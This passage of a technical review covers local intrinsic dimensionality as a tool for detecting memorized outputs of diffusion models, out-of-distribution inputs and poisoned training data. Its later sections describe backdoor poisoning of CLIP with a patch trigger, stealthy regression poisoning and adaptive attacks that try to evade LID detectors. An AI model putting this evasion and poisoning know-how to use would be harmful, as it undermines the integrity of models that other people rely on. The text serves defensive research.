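Curvature alone was hardly better than marking the whole picture. Its AUC was 86.1%, but its detection rate was only 8.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Most of the improvement came from subtracting the baseline, which suggests that comparing an LID estimate with the normal value for similar images would also help. The overlap figures are somewhat optimistic because Kim and Lee chose the best threshold for each method on the test images.

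The advantage was less consistent on version 2.1, where the attention method had higher overlap when the test included non-memorized images. About 85% of that version's memorized prompts begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce visually simple floors, which suit the attention method. Neither kind of curvature difference is meant to find a copied artistic style or a celebrity's likeness, because these can vary across the whole picture without fixing any pixels.

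### Dimension or sharpness?

A memorized image also sits on a sharp peak of the model's density. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures this sharpness without estimating a dimension. One of its measures adds up the curvature in every direction. On the flat sheet, that sum is (D − d)/σ², so d can be calculated from it when σ is small and known.

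Sharpness remains usable at higher noise, where local dimension is no longer meaningful. Jeon and colleagues trained a model on many handwritten 3s and one repeated picture of a 9. The curvatures for the 9 already differed from those for a 3 at the first step of generation, before any digit was visible.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a related sum to stop copying early. They monitored a CIFAR-10 model through all 18 steps of generation, without prompts, and set one threshold for the highest alarm score in the whole run so that repeated checks would not increase false alarms. They detected 99.8% of memorized images, typically around the eighth step, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. They excluded images of intermediate similarity to the training data from the test, and the detector must be trained on labelled examples.

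Counting directions can still add information when the curvature is uneven. A total curvature of 1,000 could come from ten directions with 100 each or from a hundred directions with 10 each. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) argues that detectors based on the length of a score vector work only if the log-density curves equally in all directions. It treats low noise as a separate case because the curvature there is uneven. LID estimates apply in this low-noise case. Their clearest advantages are that they need no caption and that researchers can compare them with data LID to investigate why a model copied an image.

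### Can it guide mitigation?

Ross and colleagues used FLIPD to find the words in a prompt that contribute most to a low dimension, then had GPT-4 rephrase them. Replacing one to eight words or word fragments made the images less similar to the training data. The images also matched the original prompt better than when the replaced words were chosen at random. However, FLIPD worked no better than the difference between scores with and without the prompt, which is simpler to compute.

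Adjusting the prompt directly to raise the estimated dimension was less successful. The images became less like the training data, but they filled with chaotic textures, because texture also raises the estimate. Jeon and colleagues instead keep the prompt and choose the random starting noise from a region where the density is less sharp. None of these methods changes the model, so a different prompt or different starting noise can still reproduce the training image.

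## Out-of-distribution inputs: combining likelihood with local dimension

A normalizing flow or a diffusion model can calculate the probability density at an input, usually called the input's likelihood. Flagging inputs with low likelihood is an unreliable way to detect images from an unfamiliar source, because a model can assign nearly all of them a higher likelihood than it assigns to familiar images.

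### Simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave one of the first reports of the problem. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one image collection and calculated likelihoods for another. Their unit was bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower value means a higher likelihood:

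| Training collection | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |

These gaps are per coordinate. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a gap of 1.125 bits per pixel makes a typical digit's density about 2^882 times that of a typical clothing picture.

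The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with SVHN pictures under a model trained on celebrity portraits. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) reproduced the failure with Glow in *OOD Detection with immature Models*.

Yet a model trained on clothing does not generate digits. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also found that models often give their own generated images lower likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. Using likelihood to distinguish the output of a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST from MNIST digits gave an AUC of 0.0%. Poor fit to the training data cannot explain that result, because the generated images come from the model's own distribution.

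### Density without mass

Kamkari and colleagues resolve the paradox by distinguishing density from probability mass. Density is mass per unit of volume, so a region can have very high density but almost no mass if its volume is small enough. A region that is thin in most directions has a very small volume, and low LID is a sign that a region is thin in this way.

A model in 100 dimensions might mix two Gaussians whose centres are far apart. The familiar one has a standard deviation of 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in the other 80. The unfamiliar one is wide in only 10 directions and narrow in the other 90. The model gives the unfamiliar Gaussian a weight of 10⁻¹², so it generates a point there about once in a trillion draws.

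A Gaussian's density is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations, so narrowing ten more directions by a factor of 100 raises the density by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The small weight reduces this by a factor of 10¹², so the unfamiliar Gaussian's density is still 10⁸ times higher. A detector that flags low likelihood would have an AUC of about 3% on random points from the two Gaussians.

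LID supplies the missing information. At distances between the narrow and wide spreads, the growth rate is about 20 around a familiar point and 10 around an unfamiliar one. Enlarging a small ball a hundredfold multiplies its probability by roughly 10⁴⁰ around the familiar point and 10²⁰ around the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar ball starts with 10⁸ times as much probability as the familiar one and ends with 10⁻¹² times as much. Density sets the starting level, and the growth rate determines how fast probability accumulates from there. (In the limit of zero distance both points have an LID of 100, so the argument again depends on growth rates at positive distances.)

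This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If a model assigned high density to a wide region of complex, unfamiliar images, that region would have a large probability mass, and the model would generate such images.

The argument shows how a model can fit its training data and still assign high density elsewhere, but not why it does so for images of house numbers in particular. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows respond mainly to fine detail and to relations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share.

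### The two-threshold test

Their detector sets one threshold for likelihood and another for estimated LID, which gives three cases:

- **Low likelihood:** flag the input. A model trained on digits flags a picture of a shirt this way.
- **High likelihood, low LID:** flag the input. A model trained on clothing flags a digit this way, whereas a test of likelihood alone would accept it.
- **High likelihood, high LID:** accept the input, because the region around it should have substantial mass.

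They estimate LID by counting the singular values above a cut-off, which they choose so that the average estimate on training images matches one based on neighbours. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUC was 93.6% with this calibration and about 73% with fixed cut-offs.

The flows' AUCs in both directions were:

| Training collection → unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | LID alone | Both thresholds |
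|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 1.4% | 98.7% |

In every row, the combined AUC equals that of the better single score. Diffusion models gave the same pattern. This partly follows from how Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUC for two thresholds. For each false-alarm rate, they take the highest detection rate among 500,000 pairs of thresholds. The search can effectively disable an unhelpful threshold, but choosing the best pair requires knowing which test images are unfamiliar.

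An operator who does not know whether the unfamiliar images will be simple or complex has to use both thresholds. If each flags 5% of familiar images, together they could flag up to 10%. The published AUCs therefore overstate how well a detector with one fixed pair of thresholds would perform. The plots for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show clear separation when both scores are used, so a fixed pair may still work well on those datasets.

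LID can't be replaced by just any measure of how peaked the density is. When Kamkari and colleagues used the length of the log-density's gradient instead, the AUC fell from 95.1% to 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 93.6% to 72.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### Typical sets and entropy

A competing explanation is that unfamiliar images can be too likely. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about e¹⁵³⁶. These samples belong to the distribution's typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore flag inputs whose likelihoods are unusually high as well as those whose likelihoods are unusually low.

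This test would also work fairly well on the two Gaussians. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch nearly four in five unfamiliar points, because their log-densities are mostly well above the familiar range. It cannot distinguish familiar from unfamiliar points when their log-densities cover the same range, even if their LIDs differ greatly. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, found that more sophisticated statistics based on the likelihoods of single images also failed.

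Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the paradox through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). If P is the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model, the average log-likelihood on P minus that on Q is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy and KL measures how badly the model matches a distribution. For the two Gaussians, the terms are 27.6 − 0 − 46.1 = −18.4, which corresponds to the density ratio of 10⁸. Losing ten wide directions lowers Q's entropy by more than the tiny weight penalizes it. Entropy and LID thus give the same account of this example, but entropy describes a whole collection, while LID can be estimated for one image.

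### Correcting for complexity or background

In 2020, Serrà and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of adding the length of the compressed image file, in bits, to the log-likelihood. A plain picture compresses well, so this adds less to its score than to a complicated picture's. The 2019 likelihood-ratio method of Ren and colleagues trains another model on corrupted images and subtracts its log-likelihood from the original model's. The corrupted images keep the general background statistics but lose much of their content, so the difference should mainly reflect content.

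Kamkari and colleagues tested both methods. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, ran them on a different flow, along with typicality, but did not run the LID test. The AUCs were:

| Method | Tested by | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and LID | Kamkari and colleagues | 95.1% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
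| Complexity correction | Kamkari and colleagues | 93.9% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | Kamkari and colleagues | 66.6% | 94.4% | 29.9% | 30.2% |
| Likelihood alone | Kim and Yoon | 88.0% | 97.9% | 2.6% | 99.7% |
| Typicality | Kim and Yoon | 77.0% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| Complexity correction | Kim and Yoon | 88.1% | 34.1% | 79.4% | 99.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | Kim and Yoon | 97.2% | 8.7% | 85.1% | 96.4% |

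Kamkari and colleagues argue that the older fixes work well only where likelihood fails, and do worse than plain likelihood elsewhere. Kim and Yoon's results support this for models trained on MNIST but hardly for those trained on SVHN. Their results also show that the paradox depends on the model, since likelihood alone reached 88.0% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, a pair on which it had failed in the earlier studies.

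The strongest scores in Kim and Yoon's comparison measured how similar each image's features, taken from a network trained on ImageNet, were to those of familiar images. These scores did not need a generative model. The highest similarity to any familiar image had an AUC of at least 94% on all ten pairs of collections. The ImageNet network supplies outside information that the LID test does not use, but an operator who has such a network may have little use for likelihood.

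### The preference for simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested in 2018 that SVHN gets high likelihoods because its pixel values vary less than those of CIFAR-10. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested this in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* by adding faint random noise to SVHN images. The noise raised the images' pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their likelihoods fell below those of CIFAR-10. The difference in variance therefore cannot explain SVHN's high likelihoods. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of that size, which is less than two colour steps out of 255.)

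They also ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model. Nearly all the models assigned the highest densities to simple images. When they trained Glow on a single complicated image, its ranking still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the fully trained model. The tendency to assign higher density to simple images therefore depends little on the training images.

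This is a problem for the two-threshold test because familiar images also vary in complexity. The simplest ones tend to have high likelihoods and low LID estimates, just like the unfamiliar images the test is supposed to flag. In the example with two Gaussians, raising the weight of the low-dimensional one from 10⁻¹² to one half would make its points familiar. Their density would rise but their LID would stay at about 10, so a test calibrated to flag that value would flag half of the model's distribution. Low LID implies negligible mass only if the density is not high enough to compensate, and two separate thresholds do not check this.

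### When unfamiliar images are not simple

The LID threshold helps only if unfamiliar images with high likelihoods have a lower local dimension than familiar ones. Many standard tests favour this assumption by pairing photographs with house numbers, or clothing with digits. Kamkari and colleagues also tested collections of more similar complexity:

| Training collection → unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Both thresholds |
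|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST → handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) | 39.4% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → celebrity portraits | 39.1% | 65.5% |

Detection is close to chance on the first three pairs. A photograph of a new kind of animal in an ordinary setting may have neither an unusual likelihood nor an unusual LID.

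The LID threshold fails when the training images are simple and the unfamiliar ones are complex. For clothing images under a model trained on digits, its AUC was 0.6%. Detection then depends entirely on likelihood, which usually worked well in these tests. Kamkari and colleagues argue that complex, unfamiliar images cannot have high likelihoods under a well-fitted model, because the region containing them would then have too much probability mass.

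That does not follow from dimension alone, because a region can have a small volume without being thin in extra directions. Suppose the unfamiliar Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1 in all 20 directions, where the familiar one has a standard deviation of 1. Its density and mass are the same as before, since 0.1²⁰ equals 0.01¹⁰. But at distances small enough to fit inside it, its local dimension is 20, the same as the familiar one's, so the test would accept its points.

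Noise could also make both thresholds miss house-number pictures. As noise increases, the pictures' likelihoods fall from above the CIFAR-10 range to below it, so at some noise level they must overlap with it. Noise also raises local dimension, so both thresholds could fail if the LID estimates reach the CIFAR-10 range before the likelihoods leave it. Kim and Yoon ran a similar noise experiment, but neither they nor Lu, Hao and Chen measured LID.

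The problem that the LID threshold addresses may rarely arise outside raw images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested 47 tabular data sets. Flow likelihood had an average AUC of 85.8%, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. They call the paradox rare, but they count a failure as paradoxical only if most other detectors do clearly better, so an AUC below 50% may not count.

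Changing the representation can also help with images. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calculates likelihoods from a classifier's internal features instead of pixels, and reports results that match those of leading detectors. This suggests that part of the paradox comes from measuring density in pixel space, where sharp edges and fine texture have a large effect.

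*EigenScore* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, but without likelihood. It measures how much the clean image could vary given a noisy version, and finds that the largest variances increase on unfamiliar inputs. The sign of an unfamiliar input is therefore greater variation along the leading directions, rather than fewer directions of variation as in the LID test.

### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

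With a classifier, LID can instead be estimated from neighbours in feature space. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) does this for segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The aim is to mark pixels that belong to none of the classes, such as those of an animal on the road. Existing methods often use the network's confidence, but a network can give a wrong class high confidence when an object is unlike anything in its training data.

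SupLID works as follows:

1. Group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small patches, called superpixels, and average the network's confidence over each patch.
2. For each of the 19 training classes, select the 400 training patches with the lowest LID estimates.
3. Multiply each selected patch's list of features by its own LID estimate, which moves it away from the origin.
4. Estimate the LID of a new patch from its 400 nearest neighbours among these rescaled points.
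5. Multiply the estimate by the patch's confidence. A low product marks the patch as unfamiliar.

Here a high estimate counts as evidence that a patch is familiar, which is the reverse of the usual interpretation. Udayangani and colleagues rescale the reference points to make them unlike familiar data, so familiar patches should fit poorly among them and get high estimates. The rescaling multiplies all the features of a patch by the same number, which changes their overall size but not their proportions, although they describe it as amplifying unimportant features. The resulting estimate describes a patch's position relative to a distorted reference set, not the data's local dimension at that patch.

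They tested the method on five collections of road scenes, using a network trained on ordinary city streets. The confidence score was energy, which combines the network's outputs for all classes before the softmax. The averages were:

| Score | AUC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 88.4% | 40.3% |
| Energy averaged over patches | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| LID alone, original reference patches | 80.9% | 54.2% |
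| LID alone, rescaled reference patches | 85.5% | 50.2% |
| Energy times mean neighbour distance | 89.7% | 38.9% |
| SupLID | 91.6% | 33.3% |

LID was a weak detector by itself but useful as a supplement. In the comparison with mean distance, which kept the same patches and reference points and replaced only the LID estimate, LID added about two percentage points of AUC. The spacing of the neighbours therefore contained information that their average distance did not. The false-alarm rate is still high for a car that has to react to what it detects.

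The gain was larger on one benchmark's official test images, which the researchers could not see. SupLID cut the energy score's false-alarm rate from 73.0% to 35.5% for unusual objects in varied settings, and from 15.5% to 11.7% for small obstacles on the road.

SupLID can also supplement networks retrained to detect unfamiliar objects, but the results are less consistent. On the same test of unusual objects, it reduced the false-alarm rate of PEBAL, a retrained detector, from 40.7% to 27.8%, but that of RPL, a stronger one, only from 11.7% to 10.4%. On a collection with artificially inserted objects, it raised PEBAL's false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 3.2%. It also raised the rate for the energy score, which needs no retraining, from 41.8% to 50.1% on a collection of real objects lost on roads.

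## Poisoned training data and wrong labels

The model learns from poisoned examples, so a few hundred of them can change how it treats later inputs, whereas an adversarial photograph causes one wrong answer. Poisoned examples also belong to the data set that supplies the neighbours for LID estimates, so they can distort the estimates for clean examples nearby and, if there are enough of them, become one another's neighbours.

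Label flipping poses a more basic problem. It changes no pixels, so every LID in pixel space stays exactly the same.

### Choosing neighbours by label

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, make LID sensitive to labels by restricting which points count as neighbours. They defend support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible and pay a penalty for training points inside the gap or on the wrong side. They define three quantities:

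- **In-class LID** uses only neighbours with the same label as the point.
- **Out-class LID** uses only neighbours with the other label.
- **Cross-class LID** is in-class LID divided by out-class LID.

Suppose a point lies in a cluster of blue points, the nearest of which are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 away. The nearest red points are 9.0, 9.2, 9.5, 9.8 and 10.0 away. With five neighbours, the ordinary LID estimate is 3.6 whatever the labels are. The label-aware estimates are:

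| Point in the blue cluster | In-class | Out-class | Cross-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no flips nearby | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.19 |
| Flipped to red, no other flips nearby | 19.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Correct label, but its nearest neighbour is flipped | 4.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Flipped to red, along with the neighbours at 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.23 |

A single flipped label is easy to spot because it raises the point's ratio from 0.19 to 5.3, but it also makes the correctly labelled point next to it look suspicious. When the labels of three nearby points are flipped together, each point has close neighbours with the same wrong label, and the example point's ratio falls almost to its value before any labels were flipped. Using only five neighbours exaggerates these effects, but a larger neighbourhood does not remove them.

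### Turning the values into weights

The defence keeps suspicious points but reduces their influence. It estimates how cross-class LID is distributed among honest points and among attacked ones, and calculates how much likelier each point's value is under the first distribution than under the second. It then fits a smooth curve to these ratios, after rescaling them:

weight = 0.55 − 0.45·tanh(a·LID − b),

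where LID is the cross-class value and a and b are fitted constants. The weights lie between 0.1 and 1 and multiply the SVM's penalty, so a point with a weight of 0.1 can pull on the boundary at most a tenth as hard as one with a weight of 1.

The learner needs examples of attacked points to estimate the second distribution. In the experiments, it used the points that the attacker had altered, but an operator would not know which points those were. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest simulating an attack instead, or asking an expert to check part of the data.

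They also replace the straight-line distance d with exp(γd²) − 1, where γ is a setting, to measure LID in the transformed space where an SVM separates the classes. The new distance always increases with d, so every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order. Near zero it behaves like squared distance, which only halves every LID, so any benefit must come from larger distances. There, doubling all the distances changes the new estimate but not the ordinary one, so the new estimate partly reflects how far away the neighbours are. That may explain why it worked better than ordinary distance, which sometimes made the SVM perform worse than it did with no defence.

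The tests used six small data sets, with 364 to 1,500 training points each: MNIST digits, four other benchmarks, and simulated radio traffic in which the task was to identify malicious transmitters. The attackers altered up to 30% of the training points. They knew the training data and the SVM's settings but not the defence. Averaged over the six data sets and all attack rates from 0% to 30%, the error rates were:

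| Attack | No defence | Label-aware LID | Least-squares SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.8% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| Flips nearest the boundary | 20.3% | 17.9% | 20.7% |
| Flips farthest from the boundary | 31.3% | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Flips chosen to maximize error | 31.4% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| Flips chosen to tilt the boundary | 33.5% | 28.2% | 28.6% |
| Altered inputs (three attacks) | 19.0% | 17.0% | 17.2% |

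The LID defence lowered the average error in all 30 combinations of data set and label-flipping attack. The largest gain was on MNIST, where the error under the boundary-tilting attack fell from 17.1% to 6.6%. But a least-squares SVM, an older method that spreads influence over all the training points, did almost as well on average in the last three rows. It also needs no examples of attacked points.

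The defence was less effective when 30% of the labels were flipped. The values for flipped and unflipped points overlapped so much that most points received the same low weight. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that flipped points affected one another's estimates, as in the last row of the worked example.

### Poisoned regression data

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price, so a point's neighbours can't be grouped by class. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues instead divide the average LID estimate of a point's neighbours by the point's own estimate. They give less weight to points whose ratio is more typical of poisoned data. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 76% compared with an undefended linear model. The comparison assumes that the neighbours are mostly clean, because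 in a tight group of poisoned points with similar estimates, every ratio would be close to 1.

A later defence, BIG-LID, is for nonlinear regression. Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the BIG-LID*, describe a procedure that doesn't need examples of attacked points:

1. Train a model on all the data, and find the training points where a small change would most affect the error on a separate validation set.
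2. Estimate LID for these influential points, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the logarithms of the estimates.
3. Mark points that probably belong to the poisoned group, give them a low weight and retrain.
4. Repeat, then keep the model with the lowest validation error.

The first step is necessary because poisoned points make up at most a tenth of the data in the tests, too few to form a clear second curve, but they are more common among the influential points. BIG-LID also marks some clean points. Removing all the marked points made predictions worse, while lowering their weights did less harm.

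BIG-LID was tested on data about house prices, heart disease and the energy use of household appliances. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. With 10% of the data poisoned, the mean squared error of an undefended model rose by 24.4% on the house data, 28.8% on the heart disease data and 7.4% on the appliance data. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the house and appliance data even when 6% of the points were poisoned. Several older defences did worse than no defence in most tests. One of these was TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors.

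Weerasinghe and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about BIG-LID and penalised high LID estimates in the attack's objective. This attack raised the error by less than 1% on all three data sets, and they conclude that BIG-LID makes adaptive attacks impractical. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the weak result mainly reflects a poor search. They attribute the failure to the changing set of neighbours, which also undermined the adaptive test of the 2018 image detector.

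An attacker may not need to know the defence at all. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, choose poisoned points that maximize

α·(prediction error) − (1 − α)·(detection risk).

The risk of detection is lowest when the poisoned points lie about one standard deviation from the regression line for the clean data, where many clean points also lie. When α was 0.1, which gave stealth far more weight than damage, most defences led to larger errors than using no defence.

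Their main comparisons do not include BIG-LID, but the attack targets an assumption that BIG-LID shares with many other defences, that poisoned points are outliers. A poisoned point placed among clean points may have an ordinary LID estimate. Defences may also fail when many points are poisoned. In one simulated example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that so many poisoned points pull the fitted line towards themselves until the clean points have the larger errors.

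### Average dimension as a warning during training

Wrong labels also enter data sets by accident. A large network usually learns general patterns first and fits the individual wrong labels later. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes using average LID to detect when this second stage begins.

Small convolutional networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with 40% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Throughout training, LID was estimated in the second-to-last layer and averaged over 1,280 test images. With correct labels, the average fell and then levelled off. With wrong labels, it fell less far and then rose, while accuracy on test images rose and then fell.

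Wrong labels may raise local intrinsic dimensionality by creating outliers. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Early in training, its activations are close to those of other cats. As the network learns the wrong label, it moves these activations towards those of dogs, where they are outliers and raise the dimension of the space around them. This argument is similar to the one about adversarial images and has the same weakness, since the high estimate may only reflect a gap in the data.

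The training method, called D2L, doesn't depend on that explanation. It detects the turning point in average LID and then changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. From then on, the network learns from a blend of each given label and its own prediction, which reduces the pressure to fit labels that differ from its predictions.

An average over many images is much more reliable than an estimate for one image. If each estimate uses 20 neighbours, sampling error is about 27% for a single image but under 1% for an average of 1,280 independent estimates. However, the average doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it can also rise when a network overfits clean data.

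*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels. Its method reached the lowest average LID, while with two older methods for correcting the loss, LID again fell and then rose. The paper presents the low value as support for its method's better accuracy on new images. But a network that placed every image at random along a line would have an LID of about 1 and classify badly, so a low average is useful only alongside a direct measure of accuracy.

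### Backdoors in image and text data

In a backdoor attack, poisoned examples train a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as the yellow sticker on the stop sign. *COLLIDER* (2022) uses LID to help choose a safer subset of the training data for ordinary classifiers. It combines LID estimates with gradient information, because poisoned examples tend to push the model's weights in unusual directions.

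*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues used a data set of 2.3 million pairs from the web. In the simplest attack, they added a small black-and-white patch to some images and gave them captions about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, made the trained model classify every test image with the patch as a banana.

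To find the poisoned pairs, they trained CLIP on the contaminated data and compared each image's representation with those in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using 16 neighbours. They tested ten attacks with different triggers and targets, made without regard to the detector. The average AUCs were:

| Score | Convolutional CLIP | Transformer CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| LID estimate | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| Distance to the 16th neighbour | 99.3% | 92.5% |
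| Simplified local outlier factor | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Dimensionality-aware outlier score | 99.4% | 91.5% |

The last score, from Anderberg and colleagues, corrects the simplified factor for local dimension. On average, the simplified factor did equally well or better without the correction. Plain distance was also about as good. The two attacks it detected least well on the transformer succeeded only 19% and 36% of the time.

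The LID estimate failed because its meaning depends on how many poisoned images there are. For the patch attack on the convolutional model, the AUCs were:

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned pairs expected per batch | LID estimate | Distance to the 16th neighbour | Dimensionality-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
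| 5% | 102 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 205 | 1.2% | 95.4% | 64.9% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, a batch usually contains only one poisoned image. That image has no close neighbours, so its dimensionality estimate is high. At higher rates, the shared trigger brings several poisoned images together. Suppose an image has 15 neighbours at a distance of 0.95 and a 16th at 1, which gives an estimate of about 21. If four of those 15 move to 0.2, the estimate drops to 2.3, even though the 16th neighbour is still at 1.

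At a 5% poisoning rate, a batch holds enough poisoned images to supply all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image, yet distance still separated poisoned images from clean ones perfectly. The poisoned images must have remained more spread out than the clean ones, even though their LID estimates were low. At 10%, the AUC of the dimensionality-aware score dropped to 64.9%, but using 256 neighbours raised it to almost 100%. The LID estimate's AUC stayed at 0% even with 256 neighbours.

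An operator could flag low estimates instead of high ones, but that requires knowing the poisoning rate, which the attacker chooses. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the LID estimate had an AUC between 43% and 61% for five of the other triggers on the convolutional model, and those attacks succeeded 67% to 98% of the time.

The distance-based scores also kept false alarms low in most of the tests on that model. For the patch attack at a 0.01% poisoning rate, the dimensionality-aware score caught 95% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 0.28% of the clean ones, or about 6,400 pairs. False alarms far outnumbered detections, but losing 6,400 of 2.3 million pairs does little harm. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Two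 other attacks still succeeded 9.6% and 15.0% of the time.

The same ranking exposed an apparent backdoor that nobody had planted. The original data contained 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption. A trigger reconstructed from these pictures changed the model's answer to that caption for 92% of test images on the researchers' own model and 99% on a publicly released one.

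Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the detection method and controlled the training process, which is more power than someone who only poisons data has. The attacker trained the model to give poisoned images a low outlier score, but detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 99.86% to 100%. They take this as evidence of robustness, but an adaptive attack that does worse than one that ignores the detector again suggests a poor search for ways to evade detection.

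A simpler adaptive attack is to poison more of the data. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web data set costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. At those prices, an attacker is unlikely to reach the 10% that caused problems for the dimensionality-aware score, but could afford the 0.1% at which the LID estimate was unreliable.
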